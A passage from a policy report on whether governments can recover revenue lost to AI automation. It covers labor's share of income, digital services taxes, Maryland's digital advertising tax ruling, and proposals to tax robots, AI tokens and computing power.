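ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* makes the fullest argument against these worries. ITIF expects AI itself to create some of the new occupations that displaced workers move into, and it points out that labor's share of American income mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet arrived. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940, which supports ITIF's expectation about new occupations.

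ITIF also calculated how far labor's share would have to fall to reduce federal revenue. It started with revenue of $4.7 trillion, a labor share of 57% and a 17% tax rate on labor income, and assumed the economy would grow at its 2004–2024 average rate. If the labor share held, revenue would reach $4.9 trillion a year later. The share would have to drop to about 52% in a single year to push revenue below $4.7 trillion, and to about 21% to keep revenue below that level for ten years. Over the past 73 years, the labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year.

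ITIF therefore concludes that governments shouldn't shift taxes from labor to capital in anticipation of a loss. It argues that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research, and so slow the growth that keeps revenue rising. If the loss never came, a state that had already raised those taxes would have given up some growth unnecessarily.

Current evidence on jobs is consistent with ITIF's view. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on the labor market appear small and somewhat mixed so far. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the evidence doesn't rule out larger effects later.

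ITIF's calculation is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out the extra tax that higher profits would bring. But it estimates when revenue would fall below the starting year's level, and that benchmark is too low because the cost of public services rises nearly every year. In the same model, each percentage-point fall in labor's share reduces revenue by about 1% from what the government would otherwise have had.

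The choice of test matters for Philadelphia, where the city's forecasters expect total wages in their area to rise by 5.5% in fiscal 2028. If automation held pay 5% below that path, total pay would still be slightly higher than the year before, so by ITIF's test the city would have lost nothing. But the city would have about $146 million less than its budget assumed, and it has to balance that budget.

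Much larger changes in labor's share are conceivable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, labor's share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

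GDP growth also rises to 15% a year. When labor's share falls that far, output has to grow by a third to keep total pay the same, which would take about two years at that rate. So even in this scenario, total pay need not be lower for long, though many people would have no pay.

Korinek and colleagues also ran a middle scenario, which matches what the median American in their survey expects. In it, GDP is 8% higher by 2030 and employment in cognitive work is 4% lower. Those job losses would be a serious problem for a city that depends on office work, but a modest one for the country as a whole.

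The two sides disagree about whether displaced workers will soon find jobs that pay about as much as their old ones. ITIF thinks this is very likely, while RAND tests what happens if they don't. National history mostly supports ITIF. But a state or city also needs the new jobs to be within its borders. In the American areas that lost factory work to robots and imports, local revenue fell because too few of the new jobs were located there.

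## Can platforms be taxed where their customers are?

An online platform can earn a great deal from a city's residents without creating any jobs there, and it may report little profit for the state to tax. A digital services tax (DST) instead applies to the revenue a large company earns from users in a place, whether or not it makes a profit there. Several countries have one, and a few American states have written narrower versions that tax advertising.

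### How a digital services tax works

Most DSTs apply only to very large companies. France's 3% tax applies to companies with revenue of more than €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France, according to TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*. Britain charges 2% and set its worldwide revenue threshold at £500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*.

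Britain taxes revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. France taxes revenue from targeted advertising and from platforms that connect users. Neither tax covers a company's sales of its own goods, so Amazon owes the British tax on the fees it charges independent sellers but not on the goods it sells itself.

France works out its share of a company's revenue by counting users, mostly from their devices' internet addresses. If a company earns €10 billion worldwide from targeted advertising and 4% of the views come from devices in France, it owes 3% of €400 million, or €12 million.

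Governments chose to tax revenue partly because they can then tax a foreign company with no office in the country, and partly because a company can't shrink its revenue by paying royalties to an affiliate. But a digital services tax, like a gross receipts tax, doesn't account for a company's costs. The table shows how a 3% tax affects companies that each have €100 million in revenue from a country's users.

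| Profit margin | Profit before the tax | Tax | Share of profit taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €40 million | €3 million | 7.5% |
| 10% | €10 million | €3 million | 30% |
| 3% | €3 million | €3 million | 100% |
| Loss of 5% | −€5 million | €3 million | None to take; the loss grows to €8 million |

Britain lets companies with very low margins calculate its digital services tax in a way that lowers their bill, to zero if they lose money on their British users. This is fairer to those companies, but it gives the tax the same weakness as a profit tax.

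### What the national taxes raise, and who pays

Britain's tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, and France's raised about €750 million in 2024. Britain's revenue from the tax has more than doubled since the first year, but it is still only around 0.1% of the country's total tax revenue. If Britain divided it by population, a city of a million people would get about £12 million a year.

Britain, France and Italy put the revenue from their digital services taxes (DSTs) into the national budget, so a city that has lost shops or office jobs to a platform gains nothing directly. Spain is a partial exception. The Basque Country and Navarre collect most of their own taxes, and they receive the DST on services supplied in their territory.

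Companies have passed at least some of the cost on to their customers. After Britain introduced its tax in 2020, Amazon raised the fees it charges sellers there by 2%, and Google added 2% to the price of ads shown in Britain and 5% in Austria, where the tax rate is 5%. Suppose a seller had been paying Amazon £15 on a £100 sale. The fee rises to £15.30, and Amazon owes about 31 pence in tax on it, nearly all of which is covered by the extra 30 pence from the seller.

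These fee changes don't show who ultimately bears the tax, because sellers may raise their prices or accept a smaller profit. Deloitte and the French law firm Taj predicted in 2019 that consumers would bear 55% of France's tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. The exact split deserves little weight because the study was a forecast and a technology industry group paid for it. The companies' price lists are better evidence that users pay a good part of the tax.

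Local shops that sell through a platform may end up paying part of a city's tax on it. The city would still collect money from the platform that would otherwise be out of its reach, but some of the tax would come from residents.

### American threats and the OECD plan

Most of the companies that owe these taxes are American, and the United States has opposed them under presidents of both parties. In January 2021 the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative found that the taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain discriminated against American companies (USTR 2021). The finding allowed it to impose tariffs under Section 301, a provision of U.S. trade law aimed at unfair foreign practices. Later that year, the United States reached compromises with those countries and France and ended the cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services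 Taxes*.

The European compromise was based on the assumption that a better system was coming. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a plan, negotiated through the OECD, to let countries tax some of the profit that the largest companies earn from customers within their borders. It would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where the customers live would divide a quarter of the profit above that margin.

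A company with €50 billion in revenue and a 30% margin makes €15 billion in profit, of which €10 billion exceeds 10% of revenue. Under the OECD plan, its customers' countries would divide the right to tax €2.5 billion of that excess. A country with 4% of the sales could tax €100 million, which would bring in €25 million at a 25% rate. A 3% digital services tax (DST) on the same sales would raise €60 million. If the company's margin were 10%, the country would get nothing under the OECD plan, but the DST would still raise €60 million.

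The OECD published the treaty text in October 2023, but the treaty can't take effect without the United States, where many of the largest companies are based. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. Countries that had promised to drop their taxes once the plan began have therefore had no reason to do so except American pressure.

That pressure grew in February 2025, when Trump told the Trade Representative to consider reopening the investigations and adding Canada, according to VATupdate's *US initiates review of other countries’ imposition of Digital Services Taxes* (2025). Canada's 3% tax applied to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, and Canada abandoned it on June 29. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion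 over five years.

India gave up its version, ending a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and a 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, while it was negotiating with Washington over trade.

European governments have mostly kept their digital services taxes despite U.S. pressure. The United States threatened the European Union with fees and restrictions on European service companies, and an EU spokesperson replied that the bloc's rules apply equally to all companies, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In April 2026, U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office had already drafted some trade actions over digital barriers, according to Hubacker's *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (2026).

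On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, overriding existing trade deals (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). He was responding to European countries considering new taxes, but Ingham (*Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, 2026) treated the threat as also covering Britain's existing 2% tax. In July, Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on technology companies. The tariffs that USTR (2026) proposed against 14 economies in November were based on a separate complaint about excess manufacturing capacity.

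A 100% tariff would cost a country that exports heavily to the United States far more than a digital services tax (DST) could raise. A government outside the United States would have to weigh that cost before taxing platforms to replace lost wage taxes.

### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

An American state that taxes platforms has to satisfy Congress and the courts, though it doesn't risk a tariff. Maryland has tested those limits with the country's first tax on digital advertising, which its legislature passed in 2020 and enacted in 2021 by overriding Governor Larry Hogan's veto.

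Maryland's digital advertising tax applies to companies with at least $100 million in revenue worldwide and $1 million from digital advertising in the state. The rate starts at 2.5% and reaches 10% for companies with more than $15 billion in worldwide revenue, but it applies only to their Maryland digital advertising revenue. The legislature exempted broadcasters and news organizations. It also barred companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Issue Papers 2026 Legislative Session*.

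Revenue from Maryland's digital ad tax is meant for the state's long-term school plan. Legislative analysts had estimated that the tax could raise up to $250 million a year, according to Conduit Street's *Digital Ad Tax Ruling Adds to Blueprint Funding Pressure* (2026), published by the association of Maryland's counties. The state had collected about $535.5 million through July 2026, according to the tax software company Avalara (2026). That is roughly $120 million a year since the tax began in 2022, less than half the top estimate. Maryland hasn't spent the money because it may have to refund it.

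The first lawsuit came within days of the veto override. Comcast won in a county court, but in July 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland threw out that ruling because the company should have gone to the Maryland Tax Court first. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the ban on listing the tax on bills because it limited free speech. The tax itself survived until August 14, 2026, when the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency despite its name, ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock TV and ordered refunds with interest.

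The state appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). The appeal could put the refunds on hold, and Maryland's higher courts may rule differently. For now, the counties have to plan school budgets around money that the state holds but may have to refund.

### The two federal limits

The first limit is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which bars states and cities from placing a tax on electronic commerce that they don't generally place on "similar" goods or services sold by other means. Maryland taxes website ads but has no statewide tax on newspaper or billboard ads, so the case over its tax depended on whether the two kinds of ads are similar, a term the Act doesn't define.

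The Tax Court heard expert testimony on that question in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026). The state's expert, a marketing professor, argued that digital advertising is a different business because software sells and places the ads automatically, often within milliseconds, and measures what each viewer does next. Apple's experts answered that digital and traditional advertising have the same buyers, sellers and aims. The court sided with Apple because it gave the most weight to purpose, and all advertising tries to get people to buy or do something.

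The second limit comes from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states and which courts also read as a restriction on state taxes. Under the Supreme Court's test, the taxed activity must have a substantial connection with the state, and the tax must be fairly apportioned, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and bear a fair relation to the services the state provides. Apple accepted that its activity met the first condition but disputed that the tax met the other three.

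The court illustrated the problem with two companies that each earn $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland. The one with $100 million in worldwide revenue owes $250,000, while the one with just over $15 billion owes $1 million. The difference comes entirely from business done outside Maryland, so the court found the tax unfairly apportioned and discriminatory.

This part of the ruling looks easier to challenge. Many states with graduated income taxes tax individuals in a similar way. New York, for example, uses a nonresident's total income to set the tax rate on the part earned in New York. Maryland also pointed to a Washington State ruling that upheld an extra 1.2% tax on banks with at least $1 billion in worldwide net income. The Tax Court replied that the Washington tax had a single rate, came on top of a tax all banks already paid, and had not faced a challenge over apportionment.

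But Maryland has to win on every ground to keep the tax. Besides the two federal limits, the court found that the tax violated due process. In one of the three cases, it also found that the exemption for news organizations violated the First Amendment, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026).

The court noted that Maryland could have had a stronger case if it had imposed a uniform sales tax on all advertising, regardless of the medium or the company's worldwide revenue.

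### Other states and Chicago

Hawaii and New Mexico already tax advertising broadly, through general taxes on nearly all business sales. Other governments have chosen narrower designs, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age*, a report for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP).

| Place | What it taxes | Rate | Expected revenue |
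|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, New Mexico | All advertising | General business tax rate | No separate figure |
| Washington State | Advertising, except in newspapers, on billboards, and on television and radio | Sales tax of 7.6% to 10.6%, including local tax | Part of about $1.1 billion for the state over two years |
| Utah | Targeted ads sold by companies with at least $1 million of such revenue in the state | 4.7% | $21.3 million in 2029 |
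| Chicago | Social media companies with data on more than 100,000 city users | 50 cents per active user per month | $31 million a year |

Utah's tax has a single rate and ignores worldwide revenue, which should help it withstand a Commerce Clause challenge. But it applies only to targeted digital ads, so the Internet Tax Freedom Act remains a problem. Washington taxes some offline advertising but exempts newspapers, billboards and broadcasters, which leaves it open to much the same objection, and Comcast is among the companies that have sued. Illinois has also enacted a tax resembling Maryland's. Officials in all three states were studying the Maryland ruling in August, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

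Washington's law helps local budgets most. The state expected its expanded sales tax, which also covers software and other services, to raise $569 million for local governments over 2026 and 2027, about half as much as it would raise for the state.

Chicago taxes social media companies by their number of users, so its revenue doesn't depend on ad prices or company profits. At $6 per user per year, $31 million in revenue implies about 5 million active accounts, or roughly two per resident. The city treats social media as an amusement, like a concert or a streaming service. An Illinois appeals court upheld Chicago's amusement tax on streaming in 2019 because the city taxed similar offline entertainment.

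Johnson also describes proposals that haven't become law. Legislators in Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey have suggested charging a fixed fee per person, such as $25 a year, to companies that hold data on many residents. A California bill to fund journalism with a 7.25% tax on targeted advertising passed the Senate in 2024 but not the Assembly.

### What a sales tax on advertising could raise

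Johnson estimates that states could raise $27 billion a year by taxing all advertising at their ordinary sales tax rates, or $16 billion by taxing only search ads and ads sold through automated auctions. California would get $4.8 billion or $2.8 billion, and Florida $2.3 billion or $1.3 billion. Local sales taxes would add more. The estimate ignores exemptions for nonprofit buyers, which would reduce the total. Any cut in advertising in response to the tax would also reduce it.

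The range is 1.1% to 1.8% of state tax revenue. A 5% fall in taxable pay would cost the average state about 1.9%, so even the broadest version would not quite cover it. The two amounts are also unconnected, so advertising spending could fall in a state where clerks are losing their jobs.

The main objection to taxing digital advertising is that advertising is a business cost. The Tax Foundation favors exempting all business purchases, including software, because the tax builds up at each stage of production. Johnson replies that advertising also funds something households consume. A viewer who pays for Netflix may owe sales tax on the subscription, while someone who watches free videos gives up attention and personal data instead, and no one owes sales tax on that exchange. Only 5% to 6% of digital advertising is aimed at other businesses, so the tax would usually build up at just one stage.

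An example supports Johnson's argument about tax build-up, but not the one about who pays. If a company spends $10 on advertising for each $100 pair of shoes, a 6% tax on advertising adds 60 cents to its costs. If the company passes that on, the shopper pays the 60 cents plus less than 4 cents in sales tax on it. Johnson accepts that advertisers, platforms and users would share the burden in unknown proportions, and suggests using some of the revenue to help low- and middle-income families.

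Another objection is that these taxes ignore profit. At Maryland's top rate of 10%, a company with a profit margin below 10% on its Maryland customers would lose money by serving them, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Fight Continues*. Alphabet and Meta, with margins of 30% or more, can easily afford the tax, but it would be harder on a company like Peacock, which lost money for years after its 2020 launch. Rates closer to an ordinary sales tax would hurt less, though they would still apply regardless of profit.

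### AI subscriptions and driverless rides

The existing taxes wouldn't cover most of the activity that replaces local workers, because an AI subscription isn't advertising and a company that sells its own software isn't running a marketplace. Maryland's definition covers ads on any software a user can open, so a chatbot that carries ads could owe the tax on its ad revenue. But if people moved from free search engines to paid chatbots, the base of the ad tax would shrink.

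A digital services tax written to include AI subscriptions would recover only part of the loss. In the earlier example of $1 million in wages, the state and city lost $63,600 when customers got the saving. A 3% tax on the $400,000 subscription would raise $12,000, less than a fifth of that loss. This is more than the $4,800 in corporate tax on the supplier, and the supplier would owe it even in a year without a profit.

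An ordinary sales tax on software would serve the same purpose at a higher rate, without a new law for large companies. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation made a similar argument about countries, proposing to extend value-added taxes, which about 170 countries have, to the digital services they don't yet cover. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, answered that corporate income taxes already fail to capture the profits of large multinationals, so governments need something new whether or not AI differs from earlier technology.

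Automation could remove rides from a tax on marketplace fees. When Uber matches a passenger with a driver for a $20 fare and keeps $5, a 3% tax on that fee could raise 15 cents. When Waymo sells the same ride in its own car through its own app, there is no marketplace fee to tax. Britain's digital services tax similarly does not apply to Amazon's sales of its own goods.

A government could close the gap by taxing the whole fare on driverless rides. A 3% tax would collect 60 cents per ride, slightly more than the 53 cents that the state and city lost in the earlier robotaxi example. But the operator in that example made $2 on each ride, so the tax would take 30% of its profit unless it raised the fare. This would be a ride tax like San Francisco's, and a city could adopt one without the rules and administration that a DST requires.

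The Internet Tax Freedom Act might not prevent a higher charge on driverless rides than on rides with drivers. Passengers book both online, so the charge would depend on whether the car has a driver, not on whether the sale took place over the internet. An Arizona appeals court used similar reasoning in 2023, when it let the state tax a payroll company's software even though the same work had been untaxed when the company's staff did it. The court held that the tax treatment had changed because the work was automated, not because it was done over the internet.

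The Maryland Tax Court accepted that an automated product and a person's labor could differ, and distinguished the Arizona case on that basis. But it also made purpose its main test, and AI tax software serves much the same purpose as an accountant. If higher courts applied that test broadly, they could threaten existing software taxes in states that don't tax the human services the software replaces.

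## Would a tax on robots, tokens or computing power recover the revenue?

A tax on platforms misses most of the software that replaces local workers, so some politicians and economists want to tax the machines and AI systems directly. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the best-known version of this argument in a 2017 interview. He said that a factory worker who earns $50,000 pays income and Social Security taxes, and that governments should collect a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same work.

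Governments did little about it. The European Parliament voted down a call for a robot tax that same month. South Korea reduced but did not end a tax break for companies that automate, and newspapers called this the world's first robot tax. In 2019 Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a presidential candidate, proposed charging large companies five years of payroll tax for each job they automated without offering the worker a comparable one. For a job paying $50,000 a year, the charge would have been about $38,000.

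Language models then shifted attention from robots to software. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Gates now wants to tax both robots and tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from the use of AI models. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) collected proposals that range from fees on data centers' water use to a surcharge on employers that displace workers.

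### Different aims for the same tax

Some supporters of these taxes want to replace the tax that workers used to pay, and others want to slow job losses. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation, according to *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026), which argues the opposite. Others, including Senator Bernie Sanders, mainly want the public to share in the wealth that AI companies create.

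Raising revenue and protecting jobs can conflict. Suppose firms in a state spend $10 million on AI software and the federal government taxes it at 20%. If the firms keep buying the software, the tax raises $2 million, but their clerks still lose their jobs. If the firms drop the software and keep the clerks, the tax raises nothing.

The state does better in the second case because the clerks keep paying state income tax. A federal tax could therefore protect a state's revenue by preventing job losses, even if the state received none of the money. If the tax doesn't change anyone's behavior, it helps the state only if Congress shares the revenue.

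In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat with a bill to tax AI tokens, called for a tax to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program. The tax can do some of both, but the more jobs it saves, the less money it raises for the program.

### The usual case against taxing machines

Most economists start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that governments should tax what people buy and earn, not the inputs that companies use to produce things. Suppose a company can process its invoices with $100 of software or $103 of clerical work. A 5% tax on software raises its price to $105, so the company pays for the clerical work instead. The invoices now cost $3 more to process, and the software tax raises nothing. If the government taxed the company's final product instead, the company would still choose the cheaper method and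 the tax would raise revenue.

Albrecht applies this to computing power, which is used for drug research, fraud detection and weather forecasts as well as office work, so a tax on it would raise costs in all of them. He also cites the Chamley-Judd result, an argument from the 1980s that governments shouldn't tax capital in the long run because such taxes discourage investment and eventually lower wages. That result is less secure than he suggests, because Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that it fails under some of the original models' own assumptions.

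The case against taxing inputs is stronger, but it assumes that the government has a better way to help people who lose from automation. In theory, the government could tax clerks at a lower rate than engineers, but real income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on their occupation.

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles explored what follows from that limit in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive, so a robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups. The best tax is about 5% in the first decade, about 2% in the second and below 1% in the third, and then disappears. It is temporary because it helps routine workers who are too far into their careers to retrain. Younger people can choose other work, and a tax that kept routine pay up would discourage them.

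*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, reached similar numbers with a different method, using estimates of how robots had changed pay at different income levels in the United States. It found that a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value would be worthwhile, and that the best tax may get smaller as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

Rates like these would replace very little revenue. The retailer in the earlier warehouse example bought $50 million of robots and cut 500 jobs, which cost the state and city $1.5 million a year in income taxes. A one-time tax of 3.7% on the robots would raise $1.85 million, which would cover about 15 months of the loss. A 1% tax would cover four months. Both papers are about narrowing pay gaps, so their rates are of little use for working out how to balance a budget.

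### Does the tax system already favor machines?

The argument against taxing inputs also assumes that other taxes don't already push companies toward machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

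A gap that large can lead companies to automate work that people do more cheaply. Suppose a week of clerical work costs an employer $1,000, of which governments take $300, and software does the same work for $970. The employer switches to save $30. But the clerk was willing to do the work for $700, so unless the clerk finds another job, $970 of software has replaced labor that cost at most $700.

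Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that lowering taxes on labor and raising taxes on capital to their optimal levels would increase employment by about 4%. They favored a separate tax on automation only if Congress couldn't make that larger change. Cutting the tax on labor is awkward for a state that depends on income tax, because it reduces revenue immediately.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu denies that the tax code favors automation. He argues that companies can deduct wages in full, and that the faster write-offs in the 2025 tax law only gave short-lived equipment the same treatment. Most longer-lived assets are still treated less favorably.

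Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, compare a company that buys a $500,000 machine with a ten-year loan to one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years. The first company can deduct the full price in the first year, while the second deducts the wages over ten years. At a 21% tax rate, both save $105,000 in tax, but with interest rates at 5%, getting that money in the first year is worth roughly $20,000 more.

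Muresianu is right about a machine that a company buys with cash, because the company deducts the cost when it pays, as it does with wages. Neither argument covers payroll tax, which matters more. On a worker who earns $50,000, an employer pays $3,825 a year for Social Security and Medicare, or $38,250 over ten years, and owes nothing comparable on the machine. The worker pays the same amount. Albrecht opposes a compute tax but accepts this point, and would fix the imbalance before creating a new tax.

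### Taxing what people buy first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, have the most developed plan for changing taxes as AI improves. They would shift taxes from labor to consumption during the period when AI is displacing some workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription or a robot delivery, but not AI that companies use in production.

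They oppose taxing robots or computing power at this stage, comparing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". But they would tax profits above the normal return on investment, which a company might earn from a monopoly or from data nobody else has. Taxing such profits doesn't discourage investment, because the company would have invested for less.

Their plan changes if AI systems come to run companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn in data centers and power plants. People would then consume a shrinking share of output, and a consumption tax would not cover the rest. Governments would have to tax the resources the AI systems accumulate, which are a broader tax base than profit. The best rate would depend on how willing people are to postpone consumption.

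In the earlier example, a firm cut $1 million of local wages and bought a $400,000 AI subscription. Korinek and Lockwood's plan would collect nothing on that subscription because the plan exempts business purchases. It would instead tax the people who end up with the money when they spend it.

A national consumption tax could work well, and it would protect the national budget better than any one state's sales tax protects that state's budget. Customers spend the $600,000 they save on other things, and the supplier's staff and shareholders spend much of the $400,000, so most of the $1 million still goes to taxable purchases somewhere. But if the staff and shareholders live in other states, the firm's own state can tax only the customers' $600,000.

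### Counting robots, tokens or chips

These taxes differ in practice because the tax office has to measure something different for each. The table shows where the revenue would go if the government in that place levied the tax.

| Tax | What it measures | Who pays first | How companies could avoid it | Where the revenue lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers, or the jobs cut | The employer | Relabel the machine, or start a new firm that never had the workers | Where the employer operates |
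| Token tax at the point of sale | Tokens sold, or their price | The AI provider | Run a free model on private computers | Where the customer is |
| Compute tax | Chips, or the calculations they perform | The data center operator | Move the computing, or write more efficient software | Where the computers are |

A robot tax is easiest to apply when one machine visibly replaces one group of workers. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a call center that replaces its staff with chatbots. A law firm that uses AI might instead hire fewer new lawyers each year without laying anyone off, and a new competitor might never hire them. A tax on job cuts would miss both cases, and it would favor the new firm over the old one. Taxing a list of tasks when machines do them would treat the firms equally, but legislators would have to keep updating the list.

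Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue instead for a token tax, a percentage added to what the AI provider charges. The tax would apply where the customer is, so a country could collect it without having any AI companies or data centers. Ohio or Scotland could do the same if it levied the tax itself.

Much of their paper deals with cheating. A provider could report fewer tokens to the tax office than it charged customers for, so Irwin and colleagues would have cloud computing companies check the count against their own records. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at an official reference price. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine the model itself. The first two checks still need technical work, so for now a tax office would have to rely on audits, the most intrusive of the three.

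A token tax may not always require counting tokens. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office can check the bill, as it does for sales tax. It would need a count if the tax were a fixed amount per token, or if a provider gave tokens away, bundled them into a flat subscription or sold them cheaply to an affiliate. A fixed amount per token would also be unfair across languages and providers, because the same sentence can take different numbers of tokens depending on the language and model.

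Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting sales to businesses. They also worry that a company could escape the tax by running a free model on its own machines, and suggest an international registry of advanced chips to find such companies. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a company using AI in its own operations would already be exempt. The worst enforcement problem would arise only if the tax covered the business use that replaces workers.

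A compute tax avoids the question of who the final user is. It can apply to the equipment or to the work it does, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Data centers are large and easy to find. But if a provider improves its software so that the same answer takes half as many FLOPs, a tax on FLOPs halves, although the answer replaces just as much human work. Albrecht points out that legislators would also have to decide whether to tax chips that draw video game graphics, and that computing can move to another country.

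Revenue from a compute tax would go to places with data centers, which are rarely the places that lose office jobs. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a similar federal tax. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) described it as a gross receipts tax on data center operators, at a low single-digit rate, to support workers and communities nationwide.

### The tax on one phone call

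Suppose a company's software handles a customer call that would have taken a person ten minutes. The software rereads the conversation before each reply, so over the whole call it reads 100,000 tokens and writes 4,000. At Anthropic's November 2025 prices for Claude Opus 4.5, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the tokens for the call cost 60 cents.

A person earning $24 an hour would have earned $4 for it. At the earlier example's rate of 8.1 cents per dollar, the state and city lose 32 cents, and the federal government loses 61 cents in payroll tax.

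| Tax on the tokens | Revenue per call | Cost of the call with tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 cents | 61 cents |
| 10% | 6 cents | 66 cents |
| 54% | 32 cents | 92 cents |

A token tax would need a rate of 54% to replace the state and city revenue alone. Even at that rate, the software would cost less than a quarter of the worker's pay, so the company would still automate the call. The rate would have to be about 570% for the software to cost as much as the worker. Where AI is this much cheaper, a modest token tax would not save the job or replace much of the revenue.

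A finished phone service costs more than the tokens it uses, so a tax on its full price would raise more than a token tax at the same rate. Token prices may also fall, which would cut the tax on each call. Irwin and colleagues discuss the possibility, known as the Jevons paradox, that people use much more of something when it gets cheaper. If the price halved and use tripled, revenue from a percentage tax would rise by half. Some of the extra use would be calls that no person had ever answered, and some would be calls taken over from workers who lose their jobs.

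Albrecht similarly argues that computing power is a small tax base, so a tax on it would need a high rate to raise much revenue, and doubling a tax's rate roughly quadruples the harm it does. He quotes Korinek, who takes the risk of job losses seriously, as saying that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making much difference.

### The bills in Congress

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the most developed token tax proposal in Congress. He introduced it with two other Democrats on August 6, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Each year, a large AI company would pay the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks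 legislation.

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of flat-price subscriptions, and its customers use tokens worth $2 billion at market prices. The tax is $30 million under the revenue formula and $40 million under the token formula, so the company owes $40 million. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, a backer of the bill said that calculating the tax both ways stops companies from lowering it by redefining a token.

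The rates rise if unemployment goes above 5% on the federal U-4 measure, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. A company that runs a freely available model would owe the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This covers the self-hosting gap that worries Irwin and colleagues, but the tax office would have to establish why a company installed the software.

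Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September that would tax digital advertising, AI use, and the "excess profits" of AI companies. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reported that the revenue would go into a worker fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Kelly's office gave no estimate of how much the taxes would raise.

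Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, criticized the way Kelly's bill measures AI use. The bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, which is about 2,500 tokens of English text, or four to five pages. If the count covers what a model produces, a two-megabyte image would be 200 units, while a short legal memo that replaced two hours of a lawyer's time would be one. The tax would bear little relation to the computing involved or the work displaced.

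Sanders has proposed both a robot tax and public ownership. A report he released in October 2025 recommended ending full deductions for equipment and adding excise taxes on automation, according to Muresianu. His June 2026 bill would instead require companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI to give the federal government enough shares to own half of each company. A company with 100 million shares could comply by issuing another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's stake.

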